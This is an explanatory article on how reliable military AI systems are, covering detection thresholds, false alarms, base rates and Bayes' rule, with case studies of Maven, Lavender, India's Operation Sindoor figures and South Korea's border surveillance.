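# How reliable AI systems are in military use: accuracy limits, false alarms and sensor failure

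## How military AI systems turn sensor data into decisions

Military AI is software that takes over work soldiers once did by looking, listening and reading, such as picking vehicles out of drone video, watching a fence at night, telling missiles from airliners on radar, listing targets and summarising intelligence reports. Most newer systems learn from examples. Developers show a model thousands of labelled images or recordings and adjust its internal settings until its answers match the labels. Because nobody writes down a rule for what a truck looks like, developers can't consult one to predict which trucks the model will fail to recognise.

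Armed forces want such software mainly because they collect more sensor data than people can examine. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a commercial example. In 2022, the technology chief of the satellite company Maxar estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to go through a single day of its imagery. Software therefore screens the data first, and people see what it selects. Whether they can rely on what they see depends on a chain of equipment and judgement that includes the AI model.

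### From camera to action

A small drone might circle three kilometres from a pickup truck that is on a dirt road and partly shaded by a tree. The drone's camera records light, or heat if it is a thermal camera, and the truck may be 40 pixels wide in the image. Dusk, dust or a dirty lens can obscure the detail that distinguishes the truck from a shed roof before any AI processes the image.

Processing removes more detail. The drone compresses its video to fit the radio link, and software then cuts the stream into frames and shrinks each one to the size the model accepts. Shrinking a frame from 3,840 pixels wide to 640 reduces the truck from 40 pixels to fewer than seven. A person watching the full-size video may clearly see a truck that is only a smudge in the frame the model receives.

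The model draws boxes around parts of the frame and gives each a label and a score between 0 and 1, such as "truck, 0.62". This score means a 62 per cent chance of a truck only if the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Having scores between 0 and 1 does not guarantee that a model is calibrated.

Someone then has to choose a threshold, the score above which the system raises an alarm or, here, puts a box on the screen. In Intel's *AI Model — YOLO11s*, a manual page for commercial drone-vision software, the default is 0.4, and Intel tells developers to recheck that figure if they switch models, since a new model may spread its scores differently. At 0.4, the truck gets a box. A few seconds later, branches cover the cab, the score drops to 0.35 and the box disappears. This is a miss, a real threat or target that the system does not flag.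 A threshold of 0.3 would bring back the truck's box but also put one on a shed roof that scored 0.33. That would be a false alarm, a flag with no real threat or target behind it. No threshold eliminates both errors unless the model scores every truck above every shed.

After an AI model detects an object in a video frame, the system still has to work out where that object is on the ground. The Pentagon began using AI on drone video in 2017 through Project Maven. According to Government Executive's *The Pentagon's New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017), Maven's model boxed and followed an object, and a Navy and Marine Corps program called Minotaur calculated its coordinates and showed it on a map. The accuracy of such coordinates depends on how accurately the drone measures its own position and the angle of its camera. An error of one degree in the angle shifts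 the calculated position of an object three kilometres away by about 50 metres, which can be the distance between a road and a house.

The system then combines the truck's position with other information, such as a radar track, an intercepted phone call, or a file that lists a nearby building as a weapons store. Sensor fusion, which combines readings from several sensors into one estimate, helps most when the sensors err in different ways. It also creates new errors. When two vehicles pass each other at a junction, the software may link the phone call to the wrong one. It may also rely on a file about the building that is years old.

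At the end of this process, an analyst sees a symbol on a map or a box on a video. The analyst can reject a bad box but has little chance of correcting a miss, because the system doesn't mark a truck that scores below the threshold.

After software detects an object, soldiers still have several judgements to make before firing. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practising these steps in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Soldiers found possible targets, identified and located them, filtered out those they could not lawfully attack, ranked the rest, assigned them to firing units and fired. An object detector helps with the early steps but not with the legal one. It can correctly label a truck without showing whether the truck belongs to a militia or a farmer, so a strike can be wrong even when the model is correct. Once an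 officer approves a strike, the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven, can send target data and fire orders directly to artillery units, as *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) describes. This prevents retyping mistakes, but a wrong coordinate also reaches the guns sooner.

### Counting right and wrong answers

Suppose the drone passes over 1,000 vehicles in a day, 20 of them enemy vehicles. The base rate, which is the share of real threats or targets among everything the system looks at, is 2 per cent. If the system flags 18 of the 20, it misses two, and its detection rate (the share of real threats or targets that it flags) is 90 per cent. If it also flags 49 of the 980 harmless vehicles, it has raised 49 false alarms, and its false-alarm rate (the share of harmless cases that it flags) is 5 per cent.

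The number of false alarms affects guards and analysts more than the false-alarm rate does. A camera with a very low rate can still interrupt guards all night if enough harmless things move in front of it.

### Five kinds of use

Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one type of military system often does not apply to another, and that people debating "military AI" should name the system they mean. This is sound advice for discussing reliability, because the same chain from sensor data to decision fails at different points depending on the job.

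The truck example involves recognising objects in imagery. Project Maven's first deployment, on video from small ScanEagle drones in the Middle East, shows a typical problem with this task. In the first days of the 2017 trial, the model correctly identified people, cars and buildings about 60 per cent of the time. Just over a week and several software updates later, the figure was around 80 per cent. The developers had trained the model on thousands of hours of archived drone video, but the new location had more scrub, fewer buildings, and animals that some of the old footage lacked. Specialists call such a difference between training data and the data a model processes in use "distribution shift". The percentages are for a prototype. By the time of Probasco's study, the Army was developing and testing new versions in 90-day cycles, and suppliers' algorithms were being added and dropped.

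In border and base surveillance, almost nothing that moves is an intruder, so false alarms can be frequent even though the camera is fixed and the scene hardly changes. South Korea's army watches the southern edge of the Demilitarized Zone from a line of general outposts. Yang's *Forward Area Modernization System Still Defective* reports that between February and June 2020 the army's older electronic system there gave a false alarm every four and a half minutes on average at each company outpost, or some 320 a day. A landing bird or a strong wind could set it off. The figure comes from the South Korean Joint Chiefs of Staff, who, as Yang notes, wanted grounds for buying a successor and so had no reason to understate the old system's faults.

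Parts of that successor are now in place. Defense Mirror's *South Korea Unveils AI-Powered Surveillance System for Army Border Security* (2025) reports that the army switched on AI image analysis at its 22nd Division in January 2025. The procurement agency had told The Korea Times (2024) that it expected software able to detect people and animals to minimize false alarms. The agency also credits new thermal cameras, installed by December 2024, with reducing false alarms, but it had declined to give Janes, the defence publisher, more information about the cameras. Missed intrusions will matter more as the guards leave. South Korea plans to cut the troops at these posts from 22,000 to 6,000 by 2040 and replace many of them with AI-enabled surveillance, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). The United States is also expanding surveillance on its own borders, under a civilian agency. EFF, a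 digital-rights group that opposes the plan, cites a government audit showing 830 surveillance towers now and 2,300 by 2034.

Air defence and attack warning leave the least time for decisions. The automated versions of the US Patriot missile system and the Navy's Aegis date from the 1980s. They used expert systems, which are rules written by hand by specialists, to sort radar tracks and, if operators switched the function on, to engage incoming missiles and aircraft. The typical disaster begins when the system classifies a friendly or civilian aircraft as a missile. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, point out that Patriot has a manual mode, in which a person decides to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system does so itself. A false identification in auto-fire mode leads directly to a launch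 unless somebody stops it, while in manual mode it does harm only if the operator believes it and acts.

A decision-support system sorts information or proposes actions and leaves the decision to a person. Examples include Ukraine's Delta, Israel's Gospel and Lavender, and the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds for the Pentagon. In 2024, Maven drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown considerably since then. Computer-vision models mark possible targets with yellow boxes. On one screen, a user selects a target, compares the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or other weapon that could reach it, orders the strike and watches the result. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, adds that commanders can have the system list targets by type, such as radar stations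 or senior commanders, and rank them, and that after an attack it can review damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

A single outdated database entry can make a platform of this kind misleading even when all its cameras and models work perfectly. Outdated maps are the leading explanation for the US strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Such errors also look more credible by the time they reach a commander, because a ranked list of targets leaves out any doubts an analyst might have had about the original picture.

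Language models, the fifth kind, write and answer questions in ordinary prose. In the Maven Smart System, that model has been Claude, made by Anthropic. Users can query documents they have uploaded, ask for possible courses of action, or have the model look for patterns across thousands of computer-vision detections. They can't check its text against an image, as they can a box drawn around a detected object. A language model can leave a crucial report out of a summary or present a guess as fluently as a fact, and any false alarms among the detections carry over into its text unmarked. The model can also change. In 2026, after Anthropic refused contract terms allowing "any lawful use" of Claude, the Pentagon required its suppliers to remove Claude from their Pentagon work and turned to other AI companies. Anthropic challenged the order in court. What users had learned about Claude's mistakes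 may not help them predict those of its replacement.

### Accuracy, reliability and maturity

Accuracy is the share of all judgements, positive and negative, that a system gets right on a given set of cases. A figure measured on clear summer days applies only to those conditions. Soldiers in the Scarlet Dragon exercises saw an algorithm's performance drop as the weather changed, until the developers reworked it.

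Blanchard and Bruun take their definition of reliability from an international standard, under which a reliable system functions as intended for a given period in a given environment. The older South Korean border system did badly on both reliability and accuracy. It had 2,749 malfunctions and errors in about five years, or roughly 1.5 a day, which is a failure of reliability. The alarm every four and a half minutes is a failure of accuracy, because the equipment was running when it produced them. The two are harder to separate with AI, because a model that meets unfamiliar conditions usually keeps producing boxes and scores instead of breaking down, and users may notice the fault only after serious harm.

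Maturity is how well anyone has demonstrated the other two, and defence agencies often grade it on a scale of readiness levels. In December 2017, Maven was around 80 per cent accurate after little more than a week in one location. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who oversaw the project, called the deployment "prototype warfare". The phrase fits because the team had a promising accuracy figure but almost no evidence of how it would hold up in another season or country.

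### How widely armed forces used such systems by late 2026

The Army's first experiment with the Maven Smart System, in August 2020, did not go especially well. Two years later the system was central to the 18th Airborne Corps' targeting, and in exercises about 20 people using it matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in the 2003 Iraq war. The comparison is between an exercise and a war, and it measures efficiency. It was still persuasive, and the system grew from about 20,000 users in 2025 to 50,000 in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

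By then every US combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as space, had Maven licences. The Marine Corps opened the system to all its units in October (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*), and the Coast Guard was pursuing it in November (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). The Ukrainian outlet BlackSeaNews reported that NATO was introducing its own version in July 2026 to follow Russian troop movements on its eastern flank. In March the Pentagon's deputy secretary had ordered that Maven become a program of record, a lasting entry in the defence budget.

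The system was used most heavily in the US campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026. It helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which CSIS puts at ten times what was previously possible, and 13,000 in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. The White House said all were legitimate military targets, but The New York Times and other media reported wrecked civilian buildings. The strike totals exclude proposals that officers rejected and do not show how many strikes they approved wrongly.

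## What an accuracy figure such as 85 per cent measures

Strike totals show how fast a force works, but measuring how often an AI system is right requires comparing its answers with the truth, case by case. The public usually sees the result as a single percentage, and two systems with the same percentage can make very different mistakes.

The examples below use 85 per cent as an illustrative value because there seems to be no published test of a military AI system, with a stated method, behind it, and there is no standard figure. An accuracy of 85 per cent sounds dependable but leaves 150 errors in 1,000 cases. According to The Strategist's *Before applying AI to war, we'd better think about its limitations* (2024), an article on an Australian defence think tank's site, expected accuracy depends on the data, the design and above all the difficulty of the task. The article suggests that in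 civilian work a good developer might reach 95 per cent on a test where a mediocre one, with the same training data, reaches 70.

### The four outcomes

MLVU's *Model Evaluation*, a university lecture on machine learning, treats a system that sorts things into two classes as a detector for one of them, the positive class. "Positive" means only that the system is meant to detect that class, as when a patient tests positive for a disease. If the positive class is military vehicles, each judgement about a vehicle has one of four outcomes.

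| | System flags it | System does not flag it |
|---|---|---|
| **Military vehicle** | Correct alarm | Miss |
| **Civilian vehicle** | False alarm | Correct silence |

Testers count how many judgements fall into each box and calculate four measures from the counts:

- Accuracy = (correct alarms + correct silences) ÷ all cases
- Detection rate = correct alarms ÷ (correct alarms + misses)
- False-alarm rate = false alarms ÷ (false alarms + correct silences)
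- Precision = correct alarms ÷ (correct alarms + false alarms)

Precision is the share of the system's alarms that are correct. It is easy to confuse with the detection rate, which engineers often call "recall" or "sensitivity". Both measures count correct alarms, but the detection rate divides them by the number of real targets instead of the number of alarms. A system can therefore reach a detection rate of 100 per cent by flagging everything, while one that flags a single obvious tank and misses 199 others has a precision of 100 per cent. A press officer may call any of the four measures "accuracy".

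### Two systems that are both 85 per cent accurate

Suppose a drone films 1,000 vehicles, of which 200 are military and 800 civilian. System A finds 170 of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 120 civilian ones. System B finds 60 military vehicles and wrongly flags 10 civilian ones.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct alarms | 170 | 60 |
| Misses | 30 | 140 |
| False alarms | 120 | 10 |
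| Correct silences | 680 | 790 |
| **Accuracy** | **85%** | **85%** |
| Detection rate | 85% | 30% |
| False-alarm rate | 15% | 1.25% |
| Precision | 59% | 86% |

Each system is right about 850 vehicles and wrong about 150. The better choice for a force depends on what happens after a vehicle is flagged. If soldiers fired at every flagged vehicle, they would fire at 120 civilian vehicles with System A and 10 with System B. If an analyst reviews the flags first, System A looks better, because the analyst can check its 290 flagged vehicles and discard the false alarms. With System B, the analyst would have to search 930 unflagged vehicles to find the 140 it missed, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

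System A could even be System B with a lower threshold. Without knowing the threshold, a reader therefore cannot tell from an accuracy figure how the system will behave when someone in the field changes it.

Any accuracy figure needs to be compared with the score a system would get by always giving the most common answer. Suppose that only 150 of the 1,000 vehicles are military. A system that never raised an alarm would be right about all 850 civilian vehicles and score 85 per cent. Its detection rate would be zero, and its precision would be undefined because it raised no alarms. The drone in the earlier example flew over 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them enemy. It was right 949 times, an accuracy of about 95 per cent, but it would have scored 98 per cent if it had never raised an alarm.

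The dependence on the mix of cases follows from the arithmetic:

Accuracy = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × (1 − false-alarm rate)

When military vehicles make up 20 per cent of the traffic, System B's accuracy is 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.9875, or 0.85. If half the vehicles were military, the same system would be 64 per cent accurate. If 2 per cent were, it would be 97 per cent accurate, but it would still miss seven military vehicles in ten. A developer could therefore raise System B's figure by adding civilian cars to the test. System A stays at 85 per cent whatever the mix, because it correctly classifies 85 per cent of each kind.

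Precision also falls when targets are rare. Lumley (2018), a biostatistician, calculated that screening 100 people with a cancer test would find one real case and flag about 25 healthy people.

Accuracy can help developers compare two versions of a model on the same set of images, with roughly equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles. It is a poor guide to how the model will perform at a border or on a battlefield, where the mix of vehicles is different and a miss and a false alarm do different kinds of harm.

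### What to ask about a reported figure

Before relying on a published percentage, a reader should find out what task the system was doing, what the testers counted, which cases they used, who decided the right answers, and how well people do on the same cases.

An accuracy figure applies only to the task tested, and "finding targets" can mean several tasks: noticing that something is there, telling a tank from a lorry, telling an enemy tank from a friendly one, working out its position, or predicting where it will be tomorrow. In 2024 TechSpot reported on Scylla, surveillance software that the US military was trying out at an army depot. The Physical Security Enterprise and Analysis Group had tested it there, and it could reportedly detect threats "with accuracy rates beyond 96 percent". This claim is better than most because it names the tester. But if the testers staged intrusions and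 the software caught 96 per cent of them, the figure is a detection rate, which doesn't count false alarms. If the figure is the share of all judgements that were right, software watching a fence that is almost always empty could match it without ever raising an alarm. The depot's security systems manager did credit the software with significantly fewer false alarms from environmental causes, but that would need a separate figure.

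What the testers count can change a score just as much. Suppose a truck is in view for 100 video frames and the model draws a box around it in 60 of them. The detection rate is 60 per cent per frame, but 100 per cent per truck if one box is enough to alert the analyst. Counting by frame can also make false alarms look less serious. If the model boxes a shed roof in two frames out of 100, the error per frame is small, but the analyst still gets an alarm. Tracking software, which links detections across frames, can improve both results by ignoring anything that appears for only a frame or two. Unmanned Systems Technology, a trade publication, warns that mean average precision, a standard score for object detectors, can understate how well a complete system performs because testers calculate it one frame at a time.

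The same score can also understate performance on small objects. Testers usually judge a box by dividing the area it shares with the true outline by the total area the two cover, and a common pass mark is 0.5. A box three pixels too far to the left scores 0.86 and passes on a truck 40 pixels wide, but scores 0.4 and fails on one seven pixels wide, even though an analyst would have looked in the right place.

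Testers cannot calculate an object detector's accuracy unless they first divide each image into tiles or list the vehicles to judge. An ordinary image has no fixed number of places without a truck, so they cannot count how often the detector was right to report nothing. Without that count, someone who calls a detector "85 per cent accurate" probably means its precision or its detection rate. A figure counted per strike measures something different, because the result of a strike also depends on the coordinates, the weapon and whether the target has moved.

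How far an accuracy figure applies elsewhere depends on the cases tested. The Strategist's article describes a hypothetical system trained to find enemy soldiers that mistakes a farmer digging a drainage ditch for a soldier digging a trench. A test without farmers would not expose that error. If testers drop blurred images that nobody could label, the score will be higher than soldiers should expect, because they will get such images in the field. An enemy may also abandon the habits that a model was trained to detect in peacetime within weeks of a war starting. A test with few cases leaves a wide margin of statistical uncertainty.

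To mark an answer right or wrong, testers need a "ground truth", a record of what was really there. For a picture of a truck, people can study the original at full size. For a hidden weapons store or a person's membership of an armed group, they may have only other intelligence to check against, and then the test measures agreement with that intelligence. Records of harmless cases are often missing. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) describes an after-action report on a system that Israel had used about two years earlier. The military had plenty of data on what its analysts considered a target but hadn't kept the candidates they rejected. This biased the system's training. It would also have hampered testing, because testers need rejected cases to work out how often a system flags things that an analyst would dismiss.

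People make mistakes on these tasks too, so 85 per cent might be better than a tired analyst's accuracy or worse than a rested one's. Maven's recognition scores, for instance, are more informative when compared with those of soldiers who saw the same images. The fairest comparison is usually between people working with the system and people working without it, given equal time.

### The Indian Army's 94 per cent

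Operation Sindoor was India's brief campaign against Pakistan in May 2025. That October, Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni, who ran the Indian Army's information systems during the campaign, told reporters that AI had located targets with more than 94 per cent accuracy. The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* gives the fullest explanation. The army had 26 years of records of Pakistani radio emissions and frequency signatures, including where each piece of equipment had moved and which unit it belonged to. It combined a model built on these records with live feeds from drones, radars and satellites. Sahni said this allowed the army to pinpoint where a gun or missile unit "would be located on the border".

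The task was to locate known kinds of equipment. It is unclear what the army counted. The 94 per cent may be the share of the system's proposed positions that really held the equipment (precision), or the share of the guns and missile units present that it located (detection rate). Either figure means little without the distance within which an estimate counted as correct. An estimate two kilometres off might tell a staff officer which valley a battery is in but be useless to a gunner who has to hit it.

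The press reports of the briefing don't give the number of cases, misses or false alarms, or explain how anyone confirmed the positions, which were in Pakistan. The army could have compared predictions with later satellite photographs, or tested the model on old records that weren't used to train it. The second test would show little about how well the model worked against an opponent at war. The count may also have left out units that kept radio silence, which are the ones an army would most like to find.

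It is also unclear whether the 94 per cent figure measures the software alone. ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India's first AI-enabled operation* reports Sahni's assurance that the strikes had a "human in the loop". If officers corrected the system's proposals before anyone scored them, the figure measures the combined accuracy of the officers and the software.

Sahni gave a second figure, or possibly the same one in other words. In Rediff's *How AI Led the Charge in Op Sindoor* (2025), he says that an application for collating electronic intelligence, trained on about 26 years of data, could track the adversary's sensors, their frequencies, their movements and their units, and that "we have achieved over 90 per cent accuracy". The officer, the briefing and the age of the data match those reported with the first figure. Reporters at the briefing also differed on other details. Rediff reports that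 the army's weather application forecasts 72 hours ahead, while ThePrint reports 48. If both figures describe one measurement, the second does not confirm the first. If there were two measurements, one was about tracking sensors and the other about locating guns and missile units.

The claim changed as other outlets repeated it. The Tribune's headline, *With AI help, hit Pak assets with 94% accuracy in Op Sindoor*, applies the figure to hitting targets rather than locating them, although the article keeps to Sahni's wording. The two are different measures, because a shell can miss a gun whose position is known perfectly or land on a decoy. The Jerusalem Post later credited the electronic-intelligence application with "almost 95 percent" accuracy in identifying enemy positions and radar units.

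Sahni was more careful about infantry, who give off far fewer signals than a radar does. Asked whether AI had located them, he referred to "reasonably assured models", satellite tracking and live feeds, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *AI Steered Planning and Targeting in Operation Sindoor, Army Says*. In News Arena India's *Domestic AI platforms used during Operation Sindoor* (2025), he listed strong testing structures among the army's top priorities, which suggests that it was still building them five months after the operation. The system may well have worked, but nobody outside the army can judge how well from the published figure.

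### Lavender's 90 per cent

More is known about the origin of the accuracy figure for Lavender, an Israeli system that rates people in Gaza from 1 to 100 by how likely they are to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or to Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Abraham's investigation for +972 Magazine, *Lavender* (2024), relied on six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously. By their account, about two weeks into the war that began in October 2023, intelligence staff checked by hand a random sample of several hundred people the system had selected and concluded that 90 per cent belonged to Hamas, and the army then approved wide use of the system's lists.

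The staff checked only people whom Lavender had already flagged, so the 90 per cent is its precision. Because people with low scores were not in the sample, the staff could not have found militants whom Lavender had missed or calculated its accuracy across all its judgements. Lavender rated most of Gaza's 2.3 million people, and its list reached 37,000 at its longest. If one in ten of those were wrong, it had wrongly listed about 3,700 people. The same errors could truthfully be reported as a false-alarm rate of around 0.2 per cent, which sounds more reassuring.

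The calculation assumes that the 90 per cent held for the whole list, which is doubtful. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) notes that officers reportedly set the threshold score above which the system could mark someone as a target. One of Abraham's sources, a senior officer, said they lowered it on days they ran short of targets. Lowering the threshold adds people with lower scores, so precision normally drops. Abraham doesn't report which threshold applied when the staff drew their sample.

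The ground truth is also questionable. A source who had worked with the military's data scientists said the training data included employees of Gaza's Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, and that the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. If the checkers used it as loosely, they would have marked a flagged civil defence worker as a correct alarm. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare* also describes the criteria as loose, putting the error at about 10 per cent "even by its own lax criteria". The checkers may also have relied on some of the surveillance records used to produce the scores, in which case a mistake in those records would have affected both the scores and the checks.

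Lavender's likely training method makes independent checking more important. Human Rights Watch describes a 2023 presentation by an Israeli intelligence officer about a tool that the organisation believes was Lavender or a closely related system. The developers gave the tool data on suspected militants and on a much larger group of unlabelled people, and had it look for others who resembled the suspects. Nobody had confirmed which of the unlabelled people were civilians, so the data can't yield a trustworthy false-alarm rate until someone investigates a sample of them.

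Even a correct entry on the list could lead to a strike on the wrong person. The senior officer said that a militant would often hand his phone to a son, an older brother or a stranger, and that the army would then bomb that person at home with his family. He attributed most of Lavender's errors to this. Abraham does not say whether the staff who checked the sample verified the name in the file or the person holding the phone, so it is unclear whether the check would have caught such cases. The 90 per cent figure also does not account for the other people in the house. Abraham's sources said that the army at that time permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, so strikes based on a list with no errors could still have killed mostly civilians.

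In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the Israeli military called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and denied that it was "a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". It also told Abraham that an analyst must independently verify every target. If so, the 90 per cent figure describes an early stage of the work, and analysts would have removed many of the errors before any strike. Abraham's sources said that for junior militants the only check was whether the target was a man, which took about 20 seconds. That check would remove women flagged by mistake but no men, so the final list would be hardly more precise than the one the software produced. The same 90 per cent would then imply far more wrongful strikes than it does under the military's account.

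Both sides offer opinions on how the tools compare with people. In a statement carried by the NZ Herald, the military said its tools had if anything "minimised collateral damage" and raised accuracy. The senior officer said he trusted a statistical mechanism much more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days before. He may have been right about that soldier, but Lavender replaced a slow investigation of each person by intelligence staff, and he gave no error rate for that process.

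## Why most alarms are false when real threats are rare

The staff who checked Lavender wanted to know what share of the people on its list belonged there. For a border camera or an air-defence radar, the equivalent is the share of alarms caused by real threats, which can be tiny even when the software judges most cases correctly. Harmless things outnumber real threats so heavily that a modest error rate on them produces most of the alarms.

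### Counting the alarms

A radar might register 10,000 contacts in a week, of which 100 are hostile. The rest are harmless objects that return an echo, such as airliners and flocks of geese. If the software flags 85 per cent of the hostile contacts and 15 per cent of the harmless ones, it detects 85 threats and misses 15, but it also raises 1,485 false alarms from the 9,900 harmless contacts. Only about 5 per cent of its 1,570 alarms are real.

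The result changes completely if hostile contacts are more common:

| Hostile contacts in 10,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 85 | 1,485 | 5% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 850 | 1,350 | 39% |
| 5,000 (50%) | 4,250 | 750 | 85% |

The software is the same in all three rows and is 85 per cent accurate in each. But an alarm has an 85 per cent chance of being real only in the bottom row, where half of all contacts are enemies, and few radars ever operate in such conditions. An officer who hears "85 per cent accurate" might wrongly conclude that any given alarm has that chance of being real.

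Software with a precision of 5 per cent can still be useful. If an analyst needs two minutes to check a contact, going through all 10,000 would take 333 hours, while checking the 1,570 alarms would take 52. The force saves more than four-fifths of the work and still finds 85 of the 100 threats. But this only works if there is time to check each alarm. A crew with seconds to decide whether to fire at an incoming missile has to act on the alarm with little or no checking, and at this base rate it would be wrong 19 times out of 20. Nuclear attack warning is the extreme case, since every alarm so far has been false.

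The lack of a flag is also less informative than it looks. Only 15 of the 8,430 unflagged contacts are hostile, so an unflagged contact is harmless 99.8 per cent of the time. But a contact picked at random was already 99 per cent likely to be harmless before the software examined it.

### Bayes' rule

The general formula behind these counts is Bayes' rule. It is easiest to use with odds, which here means the ratio of hostile contacts to harmless ones. If 100 of 10,000 contacts are hostile, the odds that a contact is hostile are 1 to 99.

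Odds after an alarm = odds before the alarm × (detection rate ÷ false-alarm rate)

Statisticians call the ratio in brackets the likelihood ratio. It measures how much more likely a hostile contact is to set off the alarm than a harmless one. Here it is 0.85 ÷ 0.15, or about 5.7, so an alarm changes odds of 1 to 99 into 5.7 to 99, or roughly 1 to 17, which is the same 5 per cent as before. If the odds start at 1 to 9, an alarm raises them to 5.7 to 9, a probability of 39 per cent.

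The formula also shows that when threats are rare, precision depends almost entirely on how often the system flags harmless things. At odds of 1 to 99, an alarm has an even chance of being real only if the likelihood ratio is 99. A perfect detection rate would raise the ratio only from 5.7 to 6.7, and precision from 5 per cent to 6. Cutting the false-alarm rate from 15 per cent to just under 0.9 per cent would raise the ratio to 99 with no change in the detection rate.

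A second source of evidence multiplies the odds again if its errors are independent of the first's. If a camera with the same detection and false-alarm rates also flags the contact, the chance that it is hostile rises from 5 per cent to 24 per cent, and a third independent alarm would raise it to 65 per cent. Independence is hard to achieve, however. A flock of birds that sets off a false alarm on one radar is likely to do the same on another radar of the same type next to it, so the second alarm adds almost no evidence.

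The starting odds are the hardest number to obtain. The example assumes them, but nobody on a quiet border knows whether one moving object in a thousand is an intruder or one in a hundred thousand. A commander who gets the starting odds wrong by a factor of ten will misjudge the odds that an alarm is real by the same factor. The starting odds also change with events. An alarm on the night after an informant warns of a raid is more likely to be real than the same alarm a month earlier, even though the equipment is the same. A force can also improve the odds by pointing its cameras at the two or three tracks that smugglers use instead of at the whole hillside.

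### What raising the threshold costs

Moving the threshold is the easiest way to reduce false alarms, because it takes only one setting change. The next table shows the same radar at four thresholds, again with 100 hostile contacts in 10,000. The figures assume that the scores of hostile and harmless contacts follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width. Real scores are less regular, but the pattern is typical.

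| Threshold | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Misses | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 94% | 30% | 6 | 2,970 | 3% |
| Medium | 85% | 15% | 15 | 1,485 | 5% |
| High | 63% | 4% | 37 | 396 | 14% |
| Very high | 40% | 1% | 60 | 99 | 29% |

Raising the threshold from medium to very high removes more than nine-tenths of the false alarms, but the radar misses another 45 hostile contacts, and seven in ten of the remaining alarms are still false. Accuracy rises from 85 to 98 per cent even though the radar now misses most of the threats. Whether the higher threshold is better depends on the consequences of each kind of error.

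To reduce both errors at once, developers have to separate the two curves, with a sharper sensor, better training examples or a closer look at the object. Adjustments made after training often involve a trade-off. *드론 AI 오탐지 39% 줄였다… 재학습 없이 정확도 높여* (김, 2026), an article in South Korea's Financial News, reports that a team at Duksung Women's University developed a correction method for drone video, where software often makes mistakes about small objects such as people and vehicles. The method cut false detections by 39 per cent without retraining the model, but the software then missed somewhat more real objects. The method may still be an improvement, which developers can test by raising the threshold on the uncorrected model until it misses as many objects as the corrected one, then comparing how many false alarms each raises.

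### Why watching all day multiplies errors

A camera's false-alarm rate may be measured per frame of video, so even a low rate can produce many false alarms. A camera running at 30 frames a second records 2,592,000 frames a day, so a rate of 0.1 per cent per frame would produce about 2,600 false alarms a day, or one every 33 seconds. Ten such cameras would produce one about every three seconds. To limit one camera to a single false alarm a day, the software could wrongly flag only one frame in 2.6 million.

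The obvious remedy is to sound the alarm only when several frames in a row are flagged. If errors in different frames were independent, the chance of five wrong flags in a row would be 0.001 to the fifth power, or one in a quadrillion, and the camera would give a false alarm about once in a million years.

In practice, errors in neighbouring frames aren't independent. Five frames cover a sixth of a second, and a bush that resembles a crouching man in one frame still resembles him in the next four. Suppose that half of the day's 2,592 wrongly flagged frames are isolated errors, and the other half come from 24 objects that the software wrongly flags for 54 frames in a row, just under two seconds each. The five-frame rule removes all the isolated errors but none of the 24 objects. The guards now get one false alarm an hour, which is far fewer than one every 33 seconds but far more than the one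 in a million years expected if errors were independent.

Requiring detections in 60 frames in a row would eliminate those 24 objects too, but not a deer that stands by the fence for ten minutes, and a real intruder may cross a gap between two trees in less than two seconds. Requiring frames to agree also causes misses. If software flags a real intruder in 85 per cent of frames, and its misses are independent, it will flag him in all of five given frames only 44 per cent of the time. The software has many more chances to detect someone who stays in view, but it may have none if he is under a camouflage net, because whatever hides him in one frame hides him in all of them.

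More frames from the same camera therefore add less evidence than you would expect from their number. A look from another angle or with a different kind of sensor usually adds more.

### The South Korean border system

South Korea's army has struggled with these problems for more than a decade. Its older border system combined CCTV with sensors, including an "optical fence" designed to sound an alarm when a person or an animal crosses or cuts it. Yang reports that the companies competing to build it failed their first evaluation, and that the army then relaxed its performance requirements considerably because commanders counted the installation as an achievement. The defence ministry later promoted it as a perfect system that could protect the front with fewer troops.

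At 320 false alarms a day, a company outpost would have had more than 48,000 in the five months that the Joint Chiefs' 2020 analysis covered. Even if one intruder had crossed there and set off the system, only about one alarm in 48,000 would have been real. Malfunctions, at about 1.5 a day, were far too few to explain the total, so birds, wind and the like must have set off most of the alarms.

The system was sensitive to birds but could still miss a person. On 3 November 2020 a North Korean man, a former gymnast who weighed about 50 kilograms, got over the fence in the Goseong area on the east coast without setting off an alarm. Yang's *GOP and Coastal Border Security Systems Were Both Inadequate* reports that the Joint Chiefs found a loose screw in a part that should have detected movement at the top of the fence, and presumed that this was why no alarm sounded. Nobody had inspected the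 system since it was completed in about 2015 or 2016.

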